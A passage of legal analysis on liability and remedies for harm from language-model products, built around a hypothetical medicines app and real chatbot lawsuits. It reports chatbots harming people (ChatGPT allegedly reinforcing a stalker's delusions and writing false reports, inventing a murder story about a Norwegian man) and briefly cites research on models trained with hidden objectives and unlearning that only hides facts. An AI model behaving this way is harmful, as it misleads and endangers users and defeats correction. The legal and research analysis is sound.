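Most continental courts have no admissibility test like Rule 702. Judges evaluate evidence freely, so they can hear evidence from a doubtful method and give it little weight. They usually appoint the expert themselves. In Germany, the court selects the expert and treats a report that one side has paid for mainly as part of that side's argument. French judges can also appoint an expert and are not bound by the expert's conclusions. Since a 2012 ruling of the Court of Cassation, however, they can't base a decision solely on a report that one party commissioned.

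A neutral expert chosen by the court helps the patient in some ways. She doesn't have to find an expert who can match the provider's, and the neutral one may get access to material the companies would not give her. But the court has to find such an expert, and many of the people who know these methods work for AI companies. A judge who cannot follow the report may also adopt it without question.

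The European Court of Human Rights addressed that danger in *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997). A young woman had died after hospital treatment, and her parents could not attend the court-appointed expert's interviews or see the documents the expert used. The Court found a breach of the right to a fair hearing, because the expert's report was likely to have a decisive influence on judges who lacked the technical knowledge to question it. The clinic's patient could rely on this ruling to demand a say in which features, questions and model versions the expert examines, while those choices can still be changed.

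### What the optimistic claim assumes

Padovan, Martins and Reed (2023) argue in *Black is the new orange* that explainable AI should allow courts to decide AI liability cases under existing law until new regimes are in place. To close the gap in proof for language models, interpretability must produce explanations that are faithful to the model, specific to the event, accessible to the claimant's expert and relevant to a legal question. It is doubtful that interpretability can meet any of these conditions at present.

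An account can be convincing without being true to the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions that an expert can check. The scores in the account must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and those interventions must put the model into the kinds of states that occurred in training. Switching off an antibiotic feature can easily fail the second condition, because the rest of the activations still reflect a conversation in which that feature would normally be on. The model's response may then show how it behaves when disrupted rather than how it normally works.

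Evidence that is **specific to the event** is hard to produce. An attribution graph explains one word, while a withdrawal schedule contains hundreds, so the expert has to decide where the schedule went wrong. If "six" had a probability of 30 percent, the graph can help to explain that probability, but not why the model's random draw picked "six" on that occasion. And if nobody kept the exact conversation, leaflets and model version, the graph describes a different computation from the one that produced the schedule.

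The claimant's expert can rarely examine the account. Anthropic (2025) released free circuit-tracing tools, but they are for popular models whose weights anyone can download. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send the model questions failed. The patient's expert would also be limited to sending questions unless a court overcame the provider's trade-secret objections. If the provider's engineers did the tracing, the patient would depend on the defendant for the evidence against it.

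Finally, a true account may not be legally relevant. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger's *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest* says explanations should fit the legal claim, as do Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell. When an algorithm discriminates, for example, the legal question is whether its results violated someone's rights, not whether its data were biased. In a strict liability claim, a medicines app that tells epilepsy patients to stop taking their drug in six days is equally defective whether the model confused the drug with an antibiotic or a leaflet had a misprint.

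Better tools could make accounts of a model's computations more accurate, and legislation or court orders could give outside experts access to the model. But the mismatch between these accounts and legal questions would remain even if researchers understood every computation in the model.

### Whether explanations are necessary

Grozdanovski, in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, argues that fair trials require more than proof that a company followed or broke the rules. He distinguishes *ad hoc* explanations, which concern matters such as compliance with the AI Act, from *post hoc* ones, which explain how a system reached a particular result. Suppose a credit-scoring system learns to reject people from ethnically mixed districts. In his view, the association the system learned between address and creditworthiness caused the discrimination, not any poor records the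 provider may have kept, and a rejected applicant needs to be able to prove that association.

When both EU liability directives were still proposals, his advice was to "presume less, prove more". A presumption based on missing paperwork can settle a case without anyone finding out what happened. He thinks this is also unfair to companies, because a defendant that doesn't understand its own system can't practically rebut the presumption. He considers evidence of average performance inadequate too. He writes that people injured by a self-driving car want to know why it turned right instead of left in their case, and have no use for five years of accident statistics.

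Part of this criticism does not apply to the Product Liability Directive that the EU adopted. Under the directive, a product can be defective even if its maker complied with every technical rule, and a claimant may use any evidence the national court accepts, including a post hoc explanation. Grozdanovski is right that the directive doesn't guarantee the claimant such an explanation. Article 9 gives the claimant access to relevant evidence that the company has or can compile from what it has, which may not include an analysis of the model's internals.

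His own cases also suggest that "necessary" is too strong. In *Cahoo v. Fast*, one of the lawsuits over Michigan's MiDAS fraud system, the court found the claimants' injuries "fairly traceable" to the contractors' conduct without asking for an explanation of how the software had gone wrong. That test only determines whether somebody may sue, and it is weaker than the but-for test. MiDAS also followed logic trees, which a programmer can read. The case therefore shows that people can sue without an explanation, but not that they can win damages over a language model without one.

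In an Arkansas case, people challenged a state agency that had made an algorithm's output binding, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour. Grozdanovski notes that nobody had to discuss whether the software met technical standards, because the wrong was relying on it automatically. He concludes from such cases that courts look for reasons to believe an output was accurate and for reasons why a person trusted it. The patient can ask the clinic why it trusted the app without examining the model's internals. The answer might be that the clinic relied on a sales brochure.

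A better argument against him is that courts often find causation without a known mechanism, as they did for smoking and lung cancer. In the 1995 *Daubert* decision, the appeals court accepted that families could prove a drug caused harm without knowing how, if they had compelling evidence that it must have done so. The families in that case lost because their statistics were too weak, not because they lacked a biological explanation. Companies in Germany and Britain had agreed to compensate many thalidomide families by the early 1970s, although researchers did not identify the protein through which the drug causes birth defects until 2010.

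Buiten and colleagues reach much the same conclusion for autonomous systems. They argue that courts will sometimes be able to attribute liability without understanding in detail what happened, by asking whether the producer tested the system for its environment and marketed it responsibly. They add that producers should not be able to argue in their defence that nobody knows what happened because the system is AI. This seems the better view for the patient's claim against the application maker. She can prove that the maker's app often gives dangerous schedules, so Bathaee's worry that opacity prevents proof of causation mostly disappears.

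The comparison with drugs fails when the question is which company in the supply chain caused the harm. Thalidomide came from an identifiable source and caused injuries that were otherwise very rare. Three companies contributed to the app that produced the six-day schedule, and statistics on the finished app can't separate their contributions. Grozdanovski has a point here, especially about defendants, because if the application maker pays and then seeks money from the provider, each needs to know whose part of the product failed.

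### Dividing blame and proving knowledge

Suppose an expert traces 50 dangerous schedules from 1,000 runs of the finished app. In 30 of them, the words "six days" depend mainly on one passage in a leaflet. In 15, they depend on features that the fine-tuning strengthened, and in five, on neither. Based on these statistics alone, the application maker would bear 60 percent of the blame for every patient. If this patient's conversation clearly belongs with the 30, the application maker's share in her case should be much higher. If it belongs with the 15, the modifier is more likely to be responsible.

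The expert can check the sorting by deleting the passage and recalculating the probability of "six days" in the patient's exact conversation. If the probability falls from 20 to 1 percent, the passage accounted for 95 percent of the risk at that point. The result doesn't depend on chance, because the expert compares probabilities rather than two randomly generated answers. The expert needs access to the model's probabilities but doesn't need a theory of what its features mean. Circuit tracing helps the expert choose which of several hundred passages to delete.

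Internal evidence could also help show whether the leaflet was wrong or the model garbled it. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies systems that, like the clinic's app, answer from supplied documents. Correct answers tended to have deep, well-connected attribution graphs, while unfaithful ones had fragmented graphs, and the paper uses this difference to estimate whether an answer is faithful. A fragmented graph would be a reason to examine the model before blaming the leaflet's author, though in the clinic case someone can also check the leaflet by reading it.

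Knowledge matters in claims for negligence and punitive damages, and in claims like the one that Google aided Character.AI. It means what people at the company knew, which an expert who looks inside the model may confuse with what the model represents. If a feature for medical danger was active while the model wrote the schedule, nobody at the provider necessarily knew that. The finding would still help the patient, because it suggests that a simple monitor on that feature could have stopped the answer, and American claimants often need to propose a safer design.

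But if the provider was already running such a monitor, and it flagged 300 conversations about stopping anti-seizure drugs in the month before the injury, the alerts and the emails about them are ordinary evidence of knowledge. A jury can understand them without learning what a feature is. They are probably the most valuable evidence the patient could get from interpretability, and she would get them through disclosure, without an expert tracing anything.

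Progress in interpretability may also narrow the development risk defence in EU law, which requires a company to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, whatever the company itself knew. If published methods for comparing models would have revealed the dangerous tendency before release, a provider or modifier that never tried them would struggle to show this.

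## What a court can order

If the patient wins, what the court can order depends on the law she sued under. The Product Liability Directive entitles her only to compensation. To make a company change the app or warn other patients, she would need to use national tort, consumer or data-protection law. American courts have broader power to issue *injunctions*, which are orders to do something or stop doing it. The UN Guiding Principles set a wider standard, and their commentary lists apologies, restitution, rehabilitation and guarantees of non-repetition as remedies alongside money.

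A court also has to direct each order to a company that can carry it out, and a change at one stage of the supply chain may leave the same model unchanged in many other products.

| Order | Who can carry it out | Effect on copies of the model in other products |
|---|---|---|
| Pay compensation | Any liable company with the money | None |
| Change the product | The application maker most easily | None, unless the provider changes a model it hosts |
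| Stop the conduct | The clinic or application maker can withdraw the app; the provider can cut off access | None, unless the provider stops serving the model to everyone |
| Correct or delete information | The application maker, with a filter or a new leaflet; the modifier or provider, by retraining | A filter protects one product; the provider's retraining reaches the products it serves but not downloaded copies |
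| Delete data or a model | Whoever holds it | None, unless the company must pass the instruction on |
| Disclose and acknowledge | Each company, from its own records | No change to the model, but other users get a warning |
| Guarantee against repetition | Each company, for its own stage | Covers only versions the company still controls |

### Money and changes to the product

Any liable company can pay damages, whatever it knows about the model. American courts usually award a single sum, so a judge or jury has to guess how long the patient's memory problems will last. German courts normally award lost earnings as a regular payment, which they can adjust later. That suits an injury with an uncertain course, if the company stays in business. But with either kind of award, the app will keep giving dangerous schedules to 5 percent of the people who ask the patient's question until somebody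 changes it.

*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that money alone rarely makes a company change its product. The paper reviews nearly 100 past remedies, from US Federal Trade Commission settlements to tobacco litigation and police reform agreements, and concludes that rich companies can absorb damages. One of its examples is a New Mexico jury's order that Meta pay $375 million, which is less than the company's average daily revenue in 2024.

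They recommend three kinds of remedy and want courts to combine them. *Harm prevention* changes the product, for instance by banning an unsafe feature or making the safest setting the default. *Harm mitigation* gives users tools to avoid or report harm. *Governance* changes how the company makes decisions, through a senior compliance officer, an outside monitor, or bonuses that don't reward the harmful practice. For the clinic's app, these might be a hand-off to a pharmacist, a button for reporting bad advice, and an independent expert who tests the app.

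They expect two common remedies to underperform. Staff training is a standard term of FTC settlements, but they found no sign that it improves design. Consent prompts do little because people tire of them and click through. A court order requiring the clinic's patients to tick a box before reading a withdrawal schedule would therefore protect very few of them.

Tech Justice Law represents claimants in chatbot cases, including *Garcia*, so it has an interest in stronger orders. The study is also better evidence of what past orders required than of whether they worked. It acknowledges that monitors have had uneven results in police cases and that governance orders can turn into box-ticking.

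Many economists of law prefer damages to injunctions. Steven Shavell set out the conditions that favor liability in a 1984 article comparing it with safety regulation, which an injunction resembles. Damages leave the choice of precaution to the company, which usually knows its product better than a judge does. In the earlier screening example, a filter on every medical answer caused more serious injuries than it prevented. A judge who hears from one injured patient, and from nobody who would lose good advice, might well order the filter. The company loses customers when it blocks good answers, so it has a reason to look for a narrower check. A judge's design may also be out of date within weeks if the company updates its model that often.

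But damages deter only a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes, and Shavell recognised that some companies can't pay and some victims never sue. If one injured patient in ten recovers €400,000, each injury costs the company €40,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to adopt a fix that costs €100,000 for each injury prevented. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell proposed in 1998 that courts divide the damages by the probability that the company has to pay, which here means multiplying them by ten. Most continental European courts award only compensation. American courts can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that these should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Added to the compensation itself, that would be just enough to reach the tenfold total in this example, but it would be too little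 if fewer victims sued.

The 1998 settlement between American states and the cigarette companies offers some support to both sides. It restricted advertising, as Chapman and colleagues would want, but it also made cigarettes more expensive, and higher prices are one of the best-established ways to reduce smoking.

A sensible compromise is for the court to set the result and let the company choose the design. The court could order the application maker to keep dangerous schedules below one in 1,000 answers to an agreed set of questions. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure would be good evidence of compliance. A US federal court must describe in reasonable detail what an injunction requires, so an order to "make the app safe" would be too vague. The application maker could comply on its own. To protect users of other apps, the court would have to direct an order at the provider,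 and a change meant for people with epilepsy might then alter answers in every product the provider serves.

### Urgent orders and Doe v. OpenAI

Courts can act within days when waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for an urgent order against OpenAI. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions and produced dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. He also allegedly used it to encode a death threat. OpenAI had deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, then restored it and apologised to him. Police arrested him in January on four felony charges, and a court found him incompetent to stand trial. On 8 April a court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a treatment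 facility.

Doe sued the next day. Her law firm's request, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), asked the judge to make OpenAI do five things:

- block the man's access to its products
- make sure he had not opened new accounts
- tell Doe if he tried to return
- warn the police and other potential victims of any threat
- preserve his chat logs and give her a copy

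California judges decide such requests by considering how likely the claimant is to win at trial and comparing the harm she would suffer without the order to the harm the defendant would suffer with it. A strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other. Doe's lawyers argued that locking one account would not harm OpenAI.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The reported terms did not include warnings to other people. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the lock mainly stopped the company from reversing that decision again. Access to the logs was more valuable. Eight days after suing, Doe was entitled to the kind of evidence that the clinic's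 patient might spend a year requesting. At the May hearing, the court was to decide whether to issue a longer injunction.

The man whose access the judge cut off was not a party to the case, and nobody heard his side. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) argues that the court-ordered cutoff raises serious First Amendment concerns, although OpenAI could have banned him on its own without raising any. At the hearing, OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The objection seems much stronger against a permanent ban than against a three-week one, and a court can address it by hearing the user before extending the order.

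Doe also wants permanent changes that would affect everyone who uses ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she is seeking punitive damages and an injunction that would stop ChatGPT from providing therapy or writing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. These terms are harder to define than a lock on one account. (Florida's attorney general asked for something far broader in September, an emergency order to stop OpenAI's model development, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.)

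The clinic's patient will presumably never open the app again, which creates a different problem if she seeks an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop asked a federal court to restrict chokeholds. The Supreme Court held that he could not seek that injunction because he hadn't shown that the police were likely to choke him again. Under that rule, the patient can sue for her own injury but can't get an order that protects the next patient. State law can allow such an order. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Doe also relies on, lets someone who has lost money or property seek an injunction for the benefit of the public.

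### Orders against false statements

German courts have ordered AI companies to stop spreading particular falsehoods. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a post by its chatbot Grok on X (Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*). xAI must ensure that Grok no longer claims that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact (heise online's *LG Hamburg*). The Munich order against Google over its AI Overviews lists each banned claim (LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026*, 2026). Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for the company's managers.

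No company can be certain of obeying such an order when a model chooses its words partly at random. If the model would repeat a banned claim 200 times a month and a filter catches 99 percent of the repetitions, two a month still reach users. German courts fine only culpable breaches, so a company with a good filter has a reasonable defence. The orders also bind only the company they name. xAI has published the weights of older Grok models, and the Hamburg order does not cover what those models write on other people's computers.

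### Correcting what a model says about a person

The GDPR entitles people to have inaccurate personal data corrected or erased. The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested that right against ChatGPT in two complaints, and regulators have yet to decide either.

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a man instead of replying that it didn't have the information. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* says OpenAI told him that it could block prompts containing his name but could not correct the date. Blocking would also have hidden everything else about him. The Austrian authority concluded that it did not have sole responsibility for the case, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI in the EU, moved it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's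 *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the case as pending in late 2025.

The other complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian father of three who, according to noyb (2025), has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

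ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the story after an OpenAI update, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. noyb attributes this to the chatbot now searching the web when someone asks about a person. Holmen and noyb still worry that the false information remains in the model. If they are right, an application that uses the same model without web search could still produce the murder story.

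Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* replies that there is nothing to correct, because a model that answers without looking anything up keeps no record of the person. This argument is fair if the model guesses a new birthday each time, but less convincing if it keeps giving the same false answer, since something in its weights must favour that answer. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous.

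Formal enforcement has achieved little so far. On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period (Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026)). Informal pressure worked better. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and added age checks. Those changes helped users in general but did not correct false statements about individuals.

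### Filters, retraining and unlearning

An *output filter* checks a model's answers and blocks or rewrites the bad ones. An application maker can add one quickly, but it doesn't change the model. Retraining the model without the offending data is more thorough and far more expensive. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At €2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about €14 million, and no court would order retraining at that cost over one date of birth.

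*Machine unlearning* is a cheaper alternative. The company trains the finished model a little more, to make it worse at the text it should forget and keep it good at everything else. One way is to minimise

L(retain) − λL(forget)

where L is the loss on each set of text and λ controls how hard the training pushes against the unwanted material. The model usually stops giving the unwanted answer, but that doesn't mean the information has gone.

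Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by *quantising* unlearned models, which means storing their weights less precisely so that they cost less to run. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantisation, and 83 percent after it. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them often cancelled the change. An application maker that compresses a corrected model to save money could therefore undo the correction without knowing it.

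Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, also in 2024, took unlearned models and retaught them some of the facts they had supposedly lost. The models then recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the others, which is strong evidence that the unlearning had hidden the facts instead of removing them.

Leaving material out before training works better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. The clinic's app has the same weakness, since a bad leaflet can supply a six-day schedule to a model that never learned one.

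A court that orders a company to delete something from a model should specify the test the model must pass and whether it must still pass after compression and further fine-tuning.

No order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A court can order the provider to take down its own copy and to tell known customers to replace theirs. But a federal injunction in the United States binds only the parties, their agents and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so a stranger who downloaded the model last year can go on using it. If the clinic's modifier had built on downloaded weights, the provider could publish a better version but could not make anyone install it.

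### Deleting data or a whole model

The FTC has ordered companies to destroy algorithms built on improperly obtained data since its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. Chapman and colleagues describe a 2024 order that required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms it had developed from them. Some orders also require a company to tell third parties to delete the data it gave them, and to get written confirmation. This requirement is the closest existing precedent for an order covering copies passed down a supply chain. However, it is hard to prove that a company has destroyed every copy, and regulators often lack the money and expertise to try.

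European regulators may have a similar power. The European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that regulators can order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully, if that is proportionate.

Proportionality makes a court much more likely to order the deletion of a fine-tuned model than of the general-purpose model it was built on. If the modifier had trained on patients' records without permission, it could delete its fine-tuned model and rebuild it cheaply from lawful data within days. Deleting the provider's general-purpose model would disable every product that depends on it. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors reflects a similar balance. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but it did not have to destroy its models.

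### Disclosure and guarantees against repetition

A court that rules for the patient acknowledges that someone wronged her, and some courts can order more. German courts can make a defendant retract a false statement of fact, and English courts can make the loser of a defamation case publish a summary of the judgment. For the clinic's patients, the most useful disclosure would be a message to everyone who received a similar schedule. The application maker can find those people if it kept its logs, but the provider often can't, because it sees only the application maker's requests and doesn't know who typed the questions.

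Publishing internal documents can help people who were never part of the lawsuit. Minnesota's 1998 tobacco settlement created a public depository for the companies' documents, and later settlements with opioid and e-cigarette companies created similar ones. Chapman and colleagues want the same for chatbot companies, along with legal protection for outside researchers. A public archive of safety tests would save the next patient who sues much of the cost of proving what a provider knew.

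To prevent repetition, they recommend an independent monitor who can inspect records and interview staff. They also want *universal holdout* experiments, in which a company exempts some users from its design changes for at least a year and compares them with everyone else. They accept that regulators and attorneys general are better placed than private claimants to supervise such measurements. Holdout experiments suit a social media feed better than a medicines app, where the comparison group would keep getting the dangerous schedules. The order would also have to require new tests whenever the provider updates the model, because an update could change the app after the monitor has approved it.

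### Confidential settlements

Courts have had few chances to make such orders in chatbot cases, partly because companies can settle first, as the defendants in *Garcia* did. A settlement may serve the patient well, because she gets her money sooner, avoids the risk of losing and doesn't have to discuss her medical history in public.

Suppose she has a 60 percent chance of winning €400,000, and a trial would cost each side €80,000 that it can't recover. She can expect to net €160,000 from a trial, and the company can expect to spend €320,000, so both do better with any settlement between those figures. If a public judgment would bring 20 more claims costing €100,000 each, the company should be willing to pay up to €2.32 million for a confidential settlement. She would have an excellent remedy, but the other 20 patients might never learn that they had a claim.

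Secrecy can hide a dangerous defect from the people it puts at risk, as it did with General Motors' faulty ignition switches. After Brooke Melton died in a crash in 2010, an engineer working for her parents' lawyer found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. General Motors settled with the family confidentially in September 2013, and most drivers heard nothing about the defect until the recall began in February 2014. The company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

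Some laws limit this kind of secrecy. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes an agreement unenforceable to the extent that it conceals a public hazard, which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. A chatbot could fit that definition, but many states have no rule as broad.

The patient could also use a settlement to get things that the Product Liability Directive does not offer. She might accept €40,000 less in return for a public account of what went wrong, a pharmacist hand-off in the app and a warning to the other patients. But after months without wages, she may not be able to afford to give up that money.

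## Redress without an individual lawsuit

The patient's claim is worth €400,000, so paying an expert €60,000 is reasonable if she can borrow the money. Most people harmed by a chatbot lose much less. Suppose another user of the app follows a bad schedule, has one short seizure and loses €2,000 in wages. He needs the same expert to test the same app, but it makes no sense to spend €60,000 to recover €2,000. If 500 people with such losses share the expert, each pays €120.

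The group can be much smaller than that. With a 60 percent chance of winning, each claimant can expect €1,200 on average, so the expert is worth hiring once more than 50 people share the fee. Lawyers' fees raise that number. But someone has to find those people, many of whom don't know that a language model had anything to do with their seizures, and pay the expert before anyone recovers any money.

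### Representative actions in the EU

The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, which has applied since June 2023, lets *qualified entities* sue on behalf of consumers. These are mostly consumer organisations that a member state has approved. They can ask a court for an injunction, redress such as compensation or refunds, or both. Consumers normally pay none of the costs if the entity loses, and the time limits on their own claims stop running while the case is pending.

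The directive applies only to breaches of the EU laws listed in its annex, which include product liability law, the GDPR and the AI Act. A consumer group could therefore sue the application maker over a defective app, but it couldn't use the directive for an ordinary negligence claim against the clinic.

To get an injunction, the group doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. Compensation is harder to get, and the rules differ by country. A Dutch court can bind all affected Dutch residents who don't opt out. In Germany, people have to register, and their claims must be essentially similar. If only 40 of the 500 users register, each one's share of the expert's fee is €1,500, which is more than the €1,200 each can expect to win.

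Outside funders could advance the money, but Germany bars an action if the funder would get more than 10 percent of the proceeds. On a €1 million claim, the funder could get at most €100,000. A funder with a 60 percent chance of earning €100,000 and a 40 percent chance of losing €150,000 in expert fees and both sides' legal costs would break even on average, so it would probably invest elsewhere.

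### Why differing facts can defeat a class

In an American *class action*, a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Federal courts allow this for damages only if the questions that class members share predominate over the individual ones. The app's users share the question of whether it was defective, but a court would have to decide separately whether each of them followed the schedule, ignored a nurse's warning or would have had a seizure anyway. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide asbestos class, partly because its members had been exposed to different products in different ways and some weren't ill.

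Claims about chatbots vary at least as much. The pastor in Law360's report says ChatGPT's advice made him delay care before an embolism, while Bowen Wan's parents say it planned her withdrawal from an epilepsy drug. A verdict for one would settle very little about the other. The evidence can also be specific to one person. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide, points out that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

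Even one event can raise two causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause his estate's suit against OpenAI while a related case went through state court. The judge refused because the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while the federal case is about the suicide (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

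Class actions work better when a company treated everyone the same way. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action over outside contractors reading users' conversations. That practice doesn't depend on what any user did next. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* describes a suit by women over sexual images of them that Grok generated. The images differ, but the harm doesn't depend on any decision the women made after Grok generated them.

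Judges can also split a case, deciding once whether the app was defective and then having each claimant prove causation separately. That would suit the clinic's patients, because they would need the expensive expert, who tests the app, only once.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

California courts can coordinate claims that are too different for a class action but similar enough to handle together. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI from four counties as proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Each claimant keeps a separate suit and has to prove separate damages, while one judge manages the evidence and decides the shared legal questions.

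The savings could be large. The lawyers who asked for coordination estimated that the first eight cases would need testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If each expert cost $60,000, the 15 would cost $900,000, or $75,000 per case when split among 12 cases. The first eight cases all concern GPT-4o, so much of the evidence about its design should be the same.

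Coordination also carries a risk, because a single ruling that ChatGPT is a service could end the strict liability claims in every case. Courts have disagreed on the same question about social media. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts a California judge who thought Facebook was more like a service with a federal judge who examined each feature of the platforms separately.

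OpenAI supported coordinating the cases. Adam Raine's parents opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over Adams's death. The Raines had sued more than two months before the next family and had the most to lose from a delay. Murphy's order delayed their case by staying every case until a trial judge was in place.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, but the written order lists 12 and leaves the thirteenth to the trial judge. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three more suits to join them, one over Mathias Habib's death and two by people who say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

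In the latest reported ruling, on 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to avoid duplicating work (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By then Microsoft was also a defendant. No jury has heard any of the cases, and no trial date appears to have been set.

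Courts in such proceedings often start with a few *bellwether* trials, whose verdicts don't bind the other claimants but help both sides estimate what the claims are worth. The parties may disagree about how to arrange these trials. When a plaintiffs' lawyer in the Los Angeles social media litigation asked to combine the second and third test trials, Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases" (Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*).

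### Public enforcement

A public authority can investigate without asking any victim to pay for an expert. What the victim gets out of it is another matter.

| Route | What it can achieve | What the injured person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Suit by a US state | Injunction, penalties, sometimes refunds | Usually nothing for an injury |
| Complaint under the AI Act | Investigation, corrective measures, fines | No right to money, or even to a decision |
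| Complaint under the GDPR | Orders about personal data, fines | A reply she can challenge in court, and possibly her data, but no damages |

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Its *Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's advertisements promoted ChatGPT for managing people's healthcare without disclosing its errors. The state is suing under its consumer protection statute and for *public nuisance*, a claim over harm to the whole community. It asks the court to stop the conduct.

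Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, and also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. The harms they list include dangerous medical advice. Iowa adds a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

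None of this is likely to pay for a broken shoulder. Florida's consumer protection statute excludes claims for personal injury and death, and civil penalties go to the state. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares the litigation to the campaign against cigarette makers. That precedent is discouraging for individuals because the 1998 settlement promised the states more than $200 billion and paid individual smokers nothing. An injured person may still benefit indirectly if a state's lawyers obtain internal test results and a court makes them public.

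In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces product rules. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not oblige it to decide the complaint or tell the patient what it found. Complaints about the provider of a general-purpose model go to the European Commission's AI Office instead. Article 89 lets companies that build on the model make these complaints, but not the people who use their products, so the application maker could complain under that article and the patient could not.

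She has stronger rights under the GDPR. A data-protection authority must investigate her complaint to the extent appropriate and tell her about its progress or outcome within three months, and she can go to court if it doesn't. But the authority doesn't have to impose a fine even when it finds a breach, and it can't award damages. It can help only if her complaint is about personal data, such as a company's refusal to give her a copy of the conversation, and a dangerous schedule isn't in itself a data-protection breach.

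### Complaining to the company

A company's own complaint procedure could be the cheapest route to redress. ChatGPT users, for example, can easily flag an answer with a thumbs-down button or report content through a web form, both for free. But OpenAI decides what to do about each report, with no outside appeal, and offers no compensation through either channel.

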